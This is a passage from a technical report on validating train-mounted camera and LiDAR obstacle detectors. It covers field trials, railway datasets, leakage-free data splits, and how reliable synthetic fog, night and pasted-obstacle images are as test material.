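A much smaller Japanese trial is easier to interpret. In *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance*, Kageyama (2024) mounted a camera, nine LiDARs and two headlights on a truck. He parked the truck on a straight test road, 50 to 600 m from people in different clothes, and recorded for ten seconds at each position by day and at night. With all nine LiDARs, the system detected a person at up to 400 m in more than 90% of the data. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a train travelling at about 80 km/h could stop within that distance. The camera alone had difficulty at night, for example with a person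 300 m away.

The published detection rates do not separate day from night, and the stationary truck produced none of the vibration of a moving train. Kageyama also predicts a range of 500 m with 14 LiDARs. This is consistent with holding the density of laser points constant, since 14 sensors would put about as many points on a square metre at 500 m as nine do at 400 m. The prediction therefore provides little evidence about the range in rain or fog, which scatter the laser light.

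Human drivers provide a useful comparison. Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues (2023), in *OSDaR23*, quote median detection distances of 240 m for a person by day and less than 60 m at night. A field trial could compare driver and camera in the same light and weather by asking the driver to press a button on seeing each staged obstacle.

The next table adds two of the smaller trials described earlier, in Serbia and China.

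| Trial | Conditions documented | Conditions claimed without details |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors4Rail, Hamburg | Route, sensors, over 500 hours | Highly varied weather and light |
| Siemens, daily service | Types of sensor | Rain, fog, snow, changing light |
| AutomatedTrain | Type of train, run from depot to station | Obstacles on the way |
| Kageyama, Japan | Day and night, 50–600 m, stationary truck | None |
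| Ćirić and colleagues, Serbia | Unlit crossing at 0 lux, clear, 18 °C | None |
| Guo and Rambach, China | Darkness, artificial rain and smog, within 80 m | None |

The trials closest to real service have the poorest public documentation, so an assessor should ask the supplier for the hours driven in each combination of conditions, the number of staged obstacles, the distance at which the system first detected each one, and the number of false alarms per hour. A supplier who kept the raw data can provide all of these figures.

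### What the public datasets cover

The public datasets complement each other. RailSem19 covers many places, OSDaR23 has many sensors, RailGoerl24 has staged hazards, and Nordland shows the same route in different seasons. The table's entries for RailSem19, OSDaR26 and Nordland come mainly from the survey by Bätz and colleagues, so "not stated" in those entries means the detail is missing from the survey. For each of the other datasets, it means the detail is missing from its creators' own description.

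| Dataset | Light | Weather | Season | Place | Staged obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | Some dark scenes, number not stated | Some snow, number not stated | Not stated | 38 countries | None |
| OSDaR23 | Not stated | Not stated | September 2021 | Hamburg | Flames, smoke, dangerous situations |
| OSDaR26 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stations, towns and countryside, locations not stated | Yes, kinds not stated |
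| RailGoerl24 | No night scenes | Not stated | One day in April 2024 | One test centre in Görlitz | People on and near the track |
| DB InfraGO 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Hamburg and Berlin | "Non-regular" scenarios, kinds not stated |
| Nordland | Not stated | Not stated | Four seasons | One 728 km route in Norway | None mentioned |
| RAIL-BENCH | Daylight only for odometry, otherwise not stated | "Diverse", no counts | Not stated | Several sources, locations not stated | Yes |

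RailSem19 is the best of these datasets for testing a change of scenery, because its 8,500 images come from 530 videos. But Bätz and colleagues found that, apart from the rails, only a few objects in each image have their own outline or box. The dataset is therefore better for testing track detection than for counting the people a system misses.

OSDaR23 consists of 45 short clips with synchronised data from cameras, LiDARs and a radar. Tagiew and colleagues list weather and time of day among the factors that a railway dataset must vary, but they do not report either for their own clips. The train recorded its latitude and longitude, so a tester with the exact recording times may be able to recover some of this information by calculating the sun's position and looking up the weather in an archive.

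The train in OSDaR23 also travelled only 426 m over 154 seconds of clips, an average of 10 km/h, so the dataset is poorly suited to testing motion blur or vibration at line speed. OSDaR26 is longer, with 77 scenes lasting about 29 minutes, and adds rural lines.

*RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) contains hazards that ordinary recordings lack. It shows amateur actors with and without warning jackets, including children, elderly people, a person lying on the track and one in a kangaroo costume. All 61 sequences come from a single day. The camera had a field of view of 85.7 degrees and a frame 1,920 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of about 1,035 pixels if lens distortion is ignored. A person 600 m away would be about 3 pixels tall, compared with 14 pixels for the long lens assumed earlier. The dataset can therefore test whether a detector recognises a person lying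 down nearby, but not whether it does so at a train's stopping distance.

DB InfraGO's 2026 dataset combines recordings from the Sensors4Rail train with others from a track maintenance vehicle, which also supplied the data for OSDaR23. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, says in its announcement that two vehicles were used to make the data as diverse as possible. A second vehicle changes the camera's height, lens and vibration, but it does not add weather conditions such as snow.

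Nordland records the same 728 km journey in four seasons, whereas RailSem19 covers 38 countries. A tester can therefore compare the same curve in summer and winter while most of the scenery stays fixed. Bätz and colleagues list Nordland as a dataset for estimating the train's motion and do not mention any labelled obstacles. It can still help test for false alarms, because if the line was clear on all four journeys, a detector that reports obstacles only in the winter recordings is reacting to the season.

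KIT's *RAIL-BENCH* (2026) provides 2,500 images for detecting objects and rails, along with common rules and a public ranking. The images were chosen by hand from OSDaR23, OSDaR26 and other recordings, and the paper also credits a regional transport company and several YouTube channels. Of the detectors that Bätz and colleagues tested, DINO-DETR did best on easy objects, scoring 39.6 against 35.1 for the YOLO detector described earlier. But the difficulty levels depend only on the size of an object's box and how much of the object is hidden, so a nearby person in dense fog at night can count as "easy". If a detector failed on every foggy image, its scores on the three difficulty levels would not show that fog was the cause.

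The benchmark's odometry set, which tests how well software estimates the train's own motion, contains only daylight recordings. Good results on it are not evidence that the software can locate the train at night.

Several newer projects aim at the missing conditions. For *TWIST* (2026), Ali, Stenger and colleagues collected images over several seasons, including in rain, snow and fog and at night. Their dataset is for detecting trains, so it cannot show whether a driverless train would detect a person. According to *D7.4* (2026), from the research partnership Europe's Rail, the annotation of a new multi-sensor dataset explicitly addresses adverse weather, but the report recommends more geographical and operational diversity. The partnership's *D7.6* (2026), which presents the finished data, still describes a lack of open, standardised datasets that adequately cover both operating conditions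 and rare, dangerous events. Germany's railway authority has also awarded a contract to record such events with cameras, radar and LiDAR, according to Eisenbahn-Bundesamt's *Aufzeichnung sicherheitsrelevanter Szenarien für die ATO-Entwicklung* (2026).

### Why large numbers can hide few conditions

DB InfraGO's dataset has 7,052,055 annotations from only 88.2 minutes of recording, or about 1,300 per second. The count is high because annotators mark the same object again in every frame from every sensor. A passenger who stands on a platform for 20 seconds, in view of four sensors that each record ten frames a second, is annotated 800 times, always in the same coat and the same light.

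The 225 wheelchair annotations in this dataset could all show a single wheelchair, since three sensors recording ten frames a second would produce that many in 7.5 seconds. A tester who treats them as 225 different wheelchairs would greatly overestimate how well the data cover wheelchair users.

| Dataset | Published count | Recordings behind it |
|---|---|---|
| DB InfraGO 2026 | 7,052,055 annotations | 88 minutes in 263 sequences |
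| OSDaR23 | 204,091 annotations | 154 seconds, from 21 original sequences |
| Nordland | 27,592 frames | About 40 hours, on four journeys |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 frames | 61 sequences from one day |
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | 530 videos |

DB InfraGO's dataset has by far the most annotations. RailSem19 has fewer images than most of the others have frames, but it probably shows more places than all of them combined. Similarly, Bätz and colleagues point out that FRSign, a collection of 105,352 French signal images, contains so many near-duplicates that its effective size is much smaller.

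New questions about existing images can also make a dataset look larger. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 20,000 questions based on 8,500 RailSem19 images and 1,500 RailGoerl24 frames. It also includes 584 "dynamic scenarios" cut from the Görlitz video. These may be useful for testing how a model reasons about a scene, but they all come from one site on one April day.

For distribution shift, counting the separate train runs, dates and places for each condition is more informative than counting frames, because ten thousand frames from one foggy morning are one example of fog. The acceptance criteria determine how much statistical weight such related frames get.

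### How a frame-level split inflates the score

Developers train a network on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The easiest way to divide a video is to shuffle its frames and use, say, 80% for training and 20% for testing. About 96% of test frames (1 − 0.2²) then have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. At ten frames a second, a train at 100 km/h moves 2.8 m between neighbouring frames. A person 600 m away grows by less than a tenth of a pixel in the long-lens image over that distance, so the network has in effect already trained on the test image and its correct answer.

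This is called *data leakage*. Suppose a man in a red jacket stands beside the same mast for 100 frames. The network can learn that this red patch beside this mast is a person, and it will then score well on the 20 test frames. The score does not show whether it would detect a woman in a grey coat at the next station.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of people in scenes it was trained on and 60% in new scenes (the numbers are invented). Testing with a frame-level split gives a detection rate of about 95%, because almost every test frame comes from a scene in the training data. Testing only on new scenes gives 60%, so the detector misses 40% of people there, eight times the 5% measured with the frame-level split.

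Splitting by clip reduces the problem but does not always remove it. Tagiew and colleagues suggest a division of OSDaR23 that keeps each of the 45 clips whole, but the clips are pieces of 21 longer sequences, and some sequences have clips in both the training and test sets. Two clips from Altona station are in the training set, and a third is in the test set. Eight of the 15 test clips come from a sequence that also supplied training clips. If all the test clips contained the same number of people, the detector in the earlier example would score 8/15 × 95% + 7/15 × 60%, or about 79%.

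Leakage also hides the effect of distribution shift. If all the fog in a dataset comes from one morning, a frame-level split puts most of that morning's frames in the training set. The detector may then score nearly as well in fog as in clear weather, even though it has only learned that morning's stretch of line, and a tester might wrongly conclude that fog does no harm.

Bätz and colleagues avoid much of this with a geographical split, in which the training, validation and test images come from different places. They do not report how much higher their scores would have been with a random split. A developer can roughly estimate the inflation by training the same network twice on equal amounts of data, once with frames split at random and once with whole places held back for testing, and subtracting the second test score from the first.

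Images can also leak between datasets. RAIL-BENCH contains frames from OSDaR23, so a team that trains on all of OSDaR23 may have trained on some of the benchmark's test scenes. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues train their own detector on RailSem19, which supplies most of the images in their benchmark. Before accepting a score, a tester needs a list of every dataset used for training, including pretraining.

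### Splitting by route, day and season

The split between training and test data should match the claim the test is meant to support. If the developer claims that a detector will work on any similar line, the test must use a line that is absent from the training data. If the train will only run on one branch line, training on that line's stations and curves is legitimate, because the train will pass the same ones in service. The test must then use weather, light and people that are not in the training data.

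Suppose an operator has recorded four routes on each of ten days, which gives 40 blocks of data. The tester reserves one route and two of the days:

| | Eight training days | Two reserved days |
|---|---|---|
| Three training routes | 24 blocks for training | 6 blocks to test new days |
| Reserved route | 8 blocks to test a new route | 2 blocks to test both together |

All of the data is used. If the score falls only on the reserved route, the detector probably depends on familiar scenery. Weather or light is more likely the cause if the score falls only on the reserved days. The two blocks recorded on both the reserved route and the reserved days are the hardest test and most closely resemble the opening of a new line.

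Training and test days need some time between them, because lying snow or overcast weather can last for a week. Assigning whole weeks to either training or testing is safer. Testing the effect of a season requires a separate experiment. For winter, the developer trains one version of the detector without any winter images and tests it on winter images, which shows how much the detector depends on having snow in its training data. The developer should train the final version on winter images and test it on a different winter.

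When a geographical split divides one line into training and test sections, the tester should also leave out a stretch between them at least as long as the camera's range of view, perhaps a kilometre. Without this gap, a camera with a long lens would record masts and platforms in the other section from 500 m before the boundary. Recordings of one place made in opposite directions should both go into training or both into testing, since they show the same buildings and possibly the same people.

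### Labelling conditions from measurements

Annotators who label the weather by eye will miss mild fog. At a visibility of 2,000 m, the scene near the train looks clear, although an object 600 m away has lost more than half its contrast. Annotators would label such an image as clear, which would lower the clear-weather score and make fog look less harmful by comparison.

Each recording should therefore include the time, the position, the sun's angle, the light level in lux, the visibility in metres and the rainfall in millimetres per hour. The tester can then sort the images automatically using the ODD limits from the branch line. If the limit between "reduced" and "poor" visibility later changes from 2,000 m to 1,500 m, the tester only needs to run the sorting again, whereas with labels such as "light fog", someone would have to look at every image. The camera's exposure time and amplification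 are also worth storing because they take no extra effort to record and help show whether a person was missed because of blur or noise.

YouTube video usually lacks most of these measurements. It can add unfamiliar scenery to a test, but it can't show that a detector works at a stated visibility.

### Staging rare obstacles

Operators cannot wait for a child to walk onto the track during a test run, so such scenes must be staged. At Görlitz, Tagiew and colleagues kept the actors safe by always moving the train away from them. The recordings show real people in realistic postures, filmed from a moving camera, but the people shrink in the image instead of growing. Tagiew and colleagues therefore rule out using the recordings for software that analyses sequences from a train moving forward. Playing the video in reverse would make the train appear to approach, but the people would appear to walk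 backwards.

The simplest way to test the detection of people at exact distances is from a stationary vehicle, as in Kageyama's trial. For a real approach at line speed, the tester can use dummies on a closed section of track. A dummy may be easier or harder to detect than a person, so the tester should first place both at the same distances in front of a parked train, within the same hour. If the detection rates differ, the tester needs to correct the dummy results or use a better dummy. Tests with an infrared camera also require a heated dummy.

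Staged recordings have to cover the conditions in which detection is weakest. RailGoerl24 includes no night scenes, although darkness causes the largest measured loss in detection. Night scenes also matter in practice, because Kageyama examined 8,343 collisions and serious disruptions involving obstacles in Japan over 20 years and found no significant difference between day and night during operating hours.

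Staged data can also contain accidental clues that a person is present. Blurring faces for privacy can teach a network to look for blurred patches instead of people, because only images with people contain such patches. Tagiew and colleagues left the actors' faces unaltered for this reason. OSDaR23 has blurred faces, so good detection of nearby people there is worth confirming on unblurred images. The crossing itself can become a clue if the crew films it only when an actor is standing on it. The tester should also film it empty on the same day and check that the detector reports nothing.

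### Keeping one route untouched

Each time developers change the network in response to a test result, the test loses some of its value. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be nearly 4 points above the versions' true level. The team may select that version in good faith and believe they have improved the detector.

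RAIL-BENCH keeps the labels for its test images secret and scores uploaded predictions automatically, so developers can't train directly on those images. They can still tune their system to the public score by uploading repeatedly. For approval, someone outside the development team should therefore hold back an entire route, with its labels, and use it to test only a version that the team considers finished. If that version fails and the developers study the failures, the route becomes development data and the next version needs a new one. Replacing the route is expensive, so the team should find most faults on other recordings first.

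Rare conditions make this harder. The branch line operates 19 hours a day, or about 6,900 hours a year. In the earlier example, twilight with lying snow in a town made up 0.1% of operating hours, so a year of recording would yield about seven hours of it. Twilight in central Europe lasts about 30 to 45 minutes, so those hours would be spread over many mornings and evenings, but they could all come from two or three spells of snow. If the data were split by whole weeks, the test set might contain only one of those spells.

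## Testing on altered and simulated images

A year of recording on the branch line may yield only two or three spells of snowy twilight. Testers can make more such scenes by altering other recordings or by simulating the railway. Altering images takes little work, and the altered images can usually keep their original labels. However, the detector may react to the alteration instead of the weather.

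Testers can make test images with filters that degrade the whole picture, programs that add fog or rain based on distance from the camera, generative models that alter a photograph, or full 3D simulation.

### Filters with graded severity

A corruption filter applies a fixed formula to an image, for instance to blur it or add noise. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) extended tests with such filters from image classification to object detection for driving. It uses 15 filters for noise, blur, weather and digital faults, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of every test image. The copies keep the original labels, and the benchmark score is the mean AP over all 75 versions.

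When the images were altered, Faster R-CNN, a common detector, kept 60% of its clean score on the photo collection PASCAL VOC and 50% on COCO. On Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, it kept only 33%, as its AP fell from 36.4 to 12.2. The PASCAL VOC figure uses a looser IoU threshold, but COCO and Cityscapes use the same measure. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. The gap between COCO and Cityscapes is therefore a warning for railways, where the people a train most needs to detect are often tiny in the image.

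Filters need very little computing time, and the tester can repeat them exactly. However, their severity levels have no physical units. "Fog, level 3" does not correspond to a visibility in metres, so a tester can't say whether it lies inside the ODD. How much a filter changes the pixels is also a poor guide to how much it harms detection. Michaelis and colleagues found that filters which changed the pixels more tended, if anything, to do slightly less harm. Scattered noise severely degrades detection even though it alters few pixels, whereas a fog filter alters every pixel but leaves most edges intact.

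Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, considered the standard filters unrealistic and added their own. They calculated the blur of real lenses with optical design software, and made their noise stronger in dark pixels, as it is in a real camera. PSPNet, the design that Siemens later used for its redrawn night images, had an average IoU of 78.8 out of 100 on clean street images. This fell to 53.9 with the standard Gaussian blur but only to 76.9 with the lens blur. It fell to 11.0 with standard Gaussian noise and to 32.4 with the more realistic noise. The standard and realistic versions were not matched in strength, so the realistic ones may just have been milder. Even so, a developer who relies on standard filters could spend months fixing a kind of blur that the train's lens never produces.

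### From filters to real weather

Michaelis and colleagues claim that robustness to filters goes together with robustness to real weather. To test this, they trained one detector on ordinary images and another on the same images plus copies with the textures of paintings. On filtered Cityscapes images, adding the copies recovered 21% of the lost AP. It helped less on real photographs from the driving collection BDD100k, recovering 12% of the loss at night and 14% in snow. Real rain hardly lowered the AP, from 27.8 to 27.6, perhaps because many of the "rainy" photographs show only wet roads.

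The result for fog looks better but is weaker evidence. The extra copies recovered 42% of the loss in the thickest fog, but the foggy images came from Foggy Cityscapes, where a program added the fog to clear photographs. The improvement therefore carried over from one kind of artificial image to another.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger comparison of many segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes. It compares each network's score on filtered images with its score on ACDC, a collection of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would mean that one predicts the other perfectly.

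| Filter | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 filters | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Filters work worst for darkness and fog, the conditions that caused the largest measured losses. Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that filters are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, although not for every type of weather, is therefore too generous for a railway. Based on the squared correlations, the fog filter accounts for about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog, and the brightness filter for 7% of the variation at night. The weak link with night is unsurprising because the standard brightness filter makes images lighter.

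The frost filter, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. Some of the high correlations may therefore exist only because good networks do well in most conditions. The correlations also don't show how much performance drops. If a filter halved every network's score and real snow cut each score by a tenth, the correlation would still be perfect.

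### Fog that depends on distance

A more realistic program applies Koschmieder's law to each pixel. If the surface in that pixel is at distance d, its new brightness is

I_fog = I_clear · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd))

where A is the brightness of the airlight. The first term weakens the scene and the second adds the veil. The program needs a distance for every pixel. A filter without distances has to treat near and far surfaces alike.

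The table compares fog at a visibility of 1,000 m with a uniform filter that keeps half the contrast everywhere.

| Distance | Contrast left in real fog | Contrast left by the uniform filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 86% | 50% |
| 200 m | 55% | 50% |
| 600 m | 17% | 50% |
| 1,000 m | 5% | 50% |

The filter matches real fog at about 230 m but at almost no other distance. It fades the ballast in front of the train, which real fog hardly affects, and leaves the track at 600 m three times as clear as it should be. The rails therefore stay visible along their whole length, whereas in real fog the far track disappears first. A detector tested on these images might miss a person on a nearby platform whom it would detect in real fog. It might also detect a person at 600 m whom it would miss in real fog, which is far more dangerous because the test would hide a real failure.

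Foggy Cityscapes does use distances. Its three fog levels have β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m (V = 3/β). They reduced the AP of Faster R-CNN from 36.4 to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 respectively. Even the lightest level has a visibility below the branch line's limit of 1,000 m, and it leaves only 5% of the contrast at 600 m. Most of the branch line's tests would need β between 0.00075 and 0.003 per metre.

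Stereo cameras, LiDAR or a depth network can supply the distances, but all of them become sparse or uncertain several hundred metres away. On straight track, the tester can also estimate the distance of the ground from the gap between the rails. Standard-gauge rails are 1.435 m apart, so with the long lens the gap is 5,000 × 1.435 / 600, or about 12 pixels, at 600 m and about 36 pixels at 200 m.

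Small errors in the distance estimate have little effect. If the estimate of 600 m is wrong by up to 10%, the remaining contrast is between 14% and 20% instead of 17%. A person missing from the distance map is a worse problem, because the program would treat that person as part of a hill 2 km behind them and remove almost all of their contrast.

After adding fog to a finished photograph, the tester should add fresh sensor noise. Real fog weakens the scene before the camera adds its noise, but a program that adds fog to a photograph weakens the scene and the noise together. At 600 m both shrink to 17%, so apart from rounding, the person stands out from the noise as well as on a clear day, and a network that amplifies contrast could recover the person.

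Simulating rain also requires models of streaks, wet ground and droplets on the pane. *JarvisIR* (2025), a project on restoring road images, simulates fog and rain with physical models but uses a generative model for snow. This makes sense because falling streaks follow fairly simple optics, whereas lying snow changes how nearly every surface looks.

### Repainting photographs with generative models

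Most recent image editors are diffusion models. During training, a program adds noise to an image in many small steps,

x_t = √(1 − b_t) · x_(t−1) + √b_t · ε

where ε is random noise and b_t sets its strength at step t. The network learns to predict the noise, which allows it to turn noise back into a picture. For editing, it also receives the original photograph and usually a written instruction.

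Diffusion models can make changes that simple filters cannot. Mortimer and Maehlisch (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics*, add snow to the ground in labelled outdoor images. They use the altered images for training, but a tester could use the same method to cover railway sleepers with snow.

The editor may also change things that should stay the same. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) uses instructions such as "Add dense fog to the image" and keeps their influence low to reduce invented content. In *RealWeather* (2026), the instructions for removing rain also list what must not change, such as objects and textures on the road. Neither precaution guarantees that a distant person will remain in the image, so someone still has to check the labels against the edited images.

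Written instructions give poor control over how severe the weather looks in an edited image. *WeatherEdit* (2025) therefore uses a diffusion model only for the general look of the weather and adds rain, snow or fog as adjustable particles in a 3D scene. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) describes a simpler version that lays near, middle and far layers of rain or snow over the edited photograph. It makes heavy rain by adding a denser layer and more haze to the light-rain image, without repainting the photograph again, so any difference in score between the two must come from the added rain and haze. The light and heavy snow images used different instructions, so a difference between their scores could also come from the repainting.

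*Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that removes the existing weather from a video and then adds new weather. In one example, a detector missed trains in dense fog but found them after the model removed the fog. The method works only on fairly short clips and does not run in real time.

In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether repainted images give the right score. They trained one road detector on daytime images and another on day and night images, then tested both on real night images and on day images that a generator had repainted as night. The table gives the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

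| Detector trained on | Real day | Repainted night | Repainted by the wrong generator | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 52.6 | 37.2 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Day and night | 51.7 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 41.1 |

The detectors ranked in the same order on the repainted images as on real ones, and their scores differed by no more than two points. Testing on repainted images did underestimate the benefit of night training, since the gap between the detectors was 3.9 points instead of 5.7.

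The "wrong" generator had learned what night looks like from wildlife cameras, whose night pictures are mostly grey infrared images. By one statistical measure, its street images were further from real night images than daytime photographs are. Yet the detectors scored almost the same on them, so a matching score is weak evidence that the images are realistic. The scores did differ in the reverse swap. The day-only classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.28 on wildlife images altered by the street generator, against 0.07 on real night images.

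To achieve this quality, Hashemi and colleagues had to train each generator on real day and night images from the same collection, although not of the same scenes. Handwritten instructions to a general-purpose model worked very poorly for testing. A railway would therefore need some real night recordings from its own cameras before it could generate useful night images. Their generator also had difficulty removing daytime shadows, so a generated night image may still contain a mast's shadow from the sun.

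Good results from training on synthetic images do not prove that the images are realistic either. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trained models on clear images plus one extra condition and tested them on real images from ACDC. On real fog, the score was 44.6 after training with real fog, 46.5 with synthetic fog and 48.4 with synthetic night. Synthetic night gave the highest score even though it simulates a different condition, so a higher score does not show that the training images look more like the test images. On real night images, the score was 24.5 after training with real night and 21.3 with synthetic night.

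These editors were built for roads, construction sites and open ground. For railways, *ContRail* (Alexandrescu, Petec and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to generate whole track scenes from a class map, in some versions combined with an outline drawing. Early versions had doubled or splintered rails, which longer training made less common. A track-segmentation network trained on 3,000 of the synthetic images reached an IoU of 78.3 on real images, against 78.5 for one trained on 3,000 real images. Training on both sets raised the IoU to 80.2. Each experiment took about seven hours on one graphics card.

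The images are less suitable for testing detection at long range. Alexandrescu and colleagues reduced square images from 1,080 to 512 pixels across, which would leave a person at 600 m about 7 pixels tall and 2 wide. Stable Diffusion, the model they built on, works on a compressed copy of the image in which each cell represents 8 × 8 pixels. The person would fit into a single cell, so the model could easily erase them. Editing a full-resolution crop around the far track would help, but the person would still cover only a cell or two.

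They also warn against relying on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in safety-critical work. FID is a common measure of realism that compares the statistics of two sets of images. In their experiments, the images with the best FID looked less realistic than others with a worse score.

### Pasting obstacles onto real track

Editing the weather in an image does not add obstacles that a detector has no class for, such as a cow or lost cargo. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, therefore cut objects out of PASCAL VOC photographs and pasted them onto track images from RailSem19. They smoothed the edges, matched the brightness and added blur and noise to hide the joins. The resulting dataset, *FishyRails*, has 7,142 images. The light and weather in the original track images are unchanged.

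A network tested on FishyRails learns what normal track looks like and treats everything else on the track as a possible obstacle. It evaluates each point from a patch only 21 pixels wide and must be given the track's location in the image. It reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.54 for a standard network that uses more of the scene. The standard network scored lower partly because it had learned to label whatever lies between two rails as track, so it missed small objects.

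Brucker and colleagues warn that training on inserted obstacles biases a detector. Inserted obstacles may also distort tests, because a network that examines small patches could respond to the join around a pasted object instead of the object. A tester can check this by pasting pieces of clean ballast onto the track with the same blending. If the network flags these as obstacles, part of its score comes from the joins. Flagging unaltered ballast or sand is a separate fault. The small-patch network reported sandy ground between the rails as an obstacle because its training images contained hardly any.

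Pasted objects must also be the right size. At any distance from the camera, a person 1.7 m tall should appear about 1.2 times as tall as the width between standard-gauge rails at that point. Guo and Rambach avoided some limits of existing photographs by generating obstacles with Stable Diffusion. Their prompts specify the weather and what people are doing. They could also generate images of track workers, who seldom appear in public datasets.

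### Building the railway in 3D

A 3D simulator renders everything the camera would record, including the track, the people and the weather. The tester can put a simulated child in front of a train at full speed without endangering anyone, and the simulator provides the exact position of every object. But someone has to build the scenes first, and a simplification in a 3D model, such as a person's stiff walk, appears in every image that uses the model.

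SynDRA is a synthetic railway dataset made with the game engine Unreal Engine 5. Its images show different light and weather and are labelled for segmentation. *Towards Railway Domain Adaptation for LiDAR-based 3D Detection* (Diaz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2025) extends it to SynDRA-BBox, which adds boxes around objects in camera images and LiDAR data. SynDRA-BBox contains seven level crossings and a station, with vehicles, pedestrians, fallen trees and rocks on the track. It does not yet include fog, rain or night, which are left for future work.

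The train starts about 350 m from each crossing. Under the earlier assumptions, it could stop within that distance from about 75 km/h. The narrower of the two camera views has a focal length of about 4,600 pixels, close to that of the long lens assumed here. A person 350 m away is about 22 pixels tall in this view, so the images are useful for medium distances.

The published experiments on the synthetic-to-real gap used only the LiDAR data. Diaz and colleagues trained a detector on synthetic railway data, real road data from Waymo, real railway recordings from OSDaR23, and mixtures of these, then tested every version on OSDaR23. The table gives the AP for 3D boxes, with IoU thresholds of 0.25 for people and 0.5 for cars.

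| Training data | People | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| SynDRA-BBox only | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Waymo only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OSDaR23 only | 51.6 | 48.3 |
| SynDRA-BBox and OSDaR23 | 54.7 | 66.3 |
| Waymo and OSDaR23 | 63.7 | 69.8 |
| All three | 70.4 | 59.6 |

Neither synthetic railway data (SynDRA-BBox) nor real road data (Waymo) worked on its own. With Waymo alone, the AP for people was zero, but this overstates the failure, because the AP was 35.4 when boxes were compared from above, ignoring height. The detector apparently found many people in the right place on the ground but put the boxes at the wrong height. With SynDRA-BBox alone, even the AP from above was only 0.7.

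Models trained on the mixtures did better than those trained on real railway data alone, but every mixture included OSDaR23's labelled training data. Training on the mixtures also ran for twice as many rounds, which may explain part of the gain. Adding real road data helped more than adding synthetic railway data, and combining all three kinds of data gave the best results for people but not for cars. Diaz and colleagues suspect that the simulated LiDAR has too little noise and that the simulated pedestrians are too simple. The average distance to pedestrian points also differs, at 111 m in SynDRA-BBox and 50 m in OSDaR23.

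None of these numbers measures the gap for cameras. A camera simulation may have similar faults, such as shadows without image noise or lenses without dirt, but their effect on camera images needs to be measured separately.

### Checking synthetic images against real ones

Before using a generator for dozens of conditions, the tester should check it on two or three for which real recordings exist. To check it for night, the crew parks a train, films people at measured distances by day, and films them again in the same positions after dark with the headlamps on. The generator then converts the day images to night. The real and generated night images show the same people at the same distances through the same camera, so any difference in the perception system's results between them should come from how the generator renders darkness.

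The control is a harmless edit. In the Siemens study, the same generator redrew the day images but kept them in daylight. For a 3D simulator, the control can be a virtual copy of the site in daylight.

The miss rates below are invented. Each detector looks for the same 200 people.

| Detector | Real day | Harmless edit | Synthetic night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 12% | 40% | 28% |
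| B | 6% | 9% | 33% | 22% |
| C | 8% | 10% | 31% | 35% |

For detector A, synthetic night raises the miss rate by 35 points and real night raises it by 23. The synthetic images therefore overstate the increase by 12 points, about half the real increase. The harmless edit accounts for 7 of those points. The other 5 must come from how the generator renders darkness, perhaps because it leaves out the headlamps' light.

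Treating the synthetic result as a cautious estimate is unsafe, because detector C has the lowest miss rate on synthetic night images but the highest on real ones. Subtracting the effect of the harmless edit gives 33%, 30% and 29%, which still ranks C best. A developer who relied on the synthetic results would therefore choose the detector that performs worst on real night images. One possible reason for the mismatch is that C handles darkness well but sensor noise badly, and the generator did not simulate sensor noise.

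Equal miss rates can also arise by coincidence, as the wrong generator in the road study suggests, so the tester should compare which people the detector missed in each set. If it misses 56 of the 200 people in each set and the misses are unrelated, it will miss about 16 of the same people in both. An overlap close to 56 would be much better evidence than equal miss rates that the same things make people hard to find in both sets.

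Someone also has to inspect the images at full resolution. If the system missed a person, the generator may have caused the miss by erasing them during the repainting. The sample should also include images in which the system detected the person, because a generator can draw a person more clearly than the camera would have recorded them.

The check applies only to the conditions, distances and generator version that the tester compared. A correction measured on dry nights can't be applied to wet nights. If real recordings of one wet night exist, the tester can set them aside and test whether results on the synthetic images predict results on those recordings.

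### Uses that the evidence supports

Synthetic images are most useful for finding weaknesses. If a detector fails in a generated scene, a crew can stage that scene to find out whether the failure is real. If it isn't, the crew loses only an evening. Suppose a series of rendered fog images shows detection getting much worse as visibility drops from 2,000 to 1,600 m. The operator can then send out the test train on days when visibility is in that range, which is much better than just waiting for fog.

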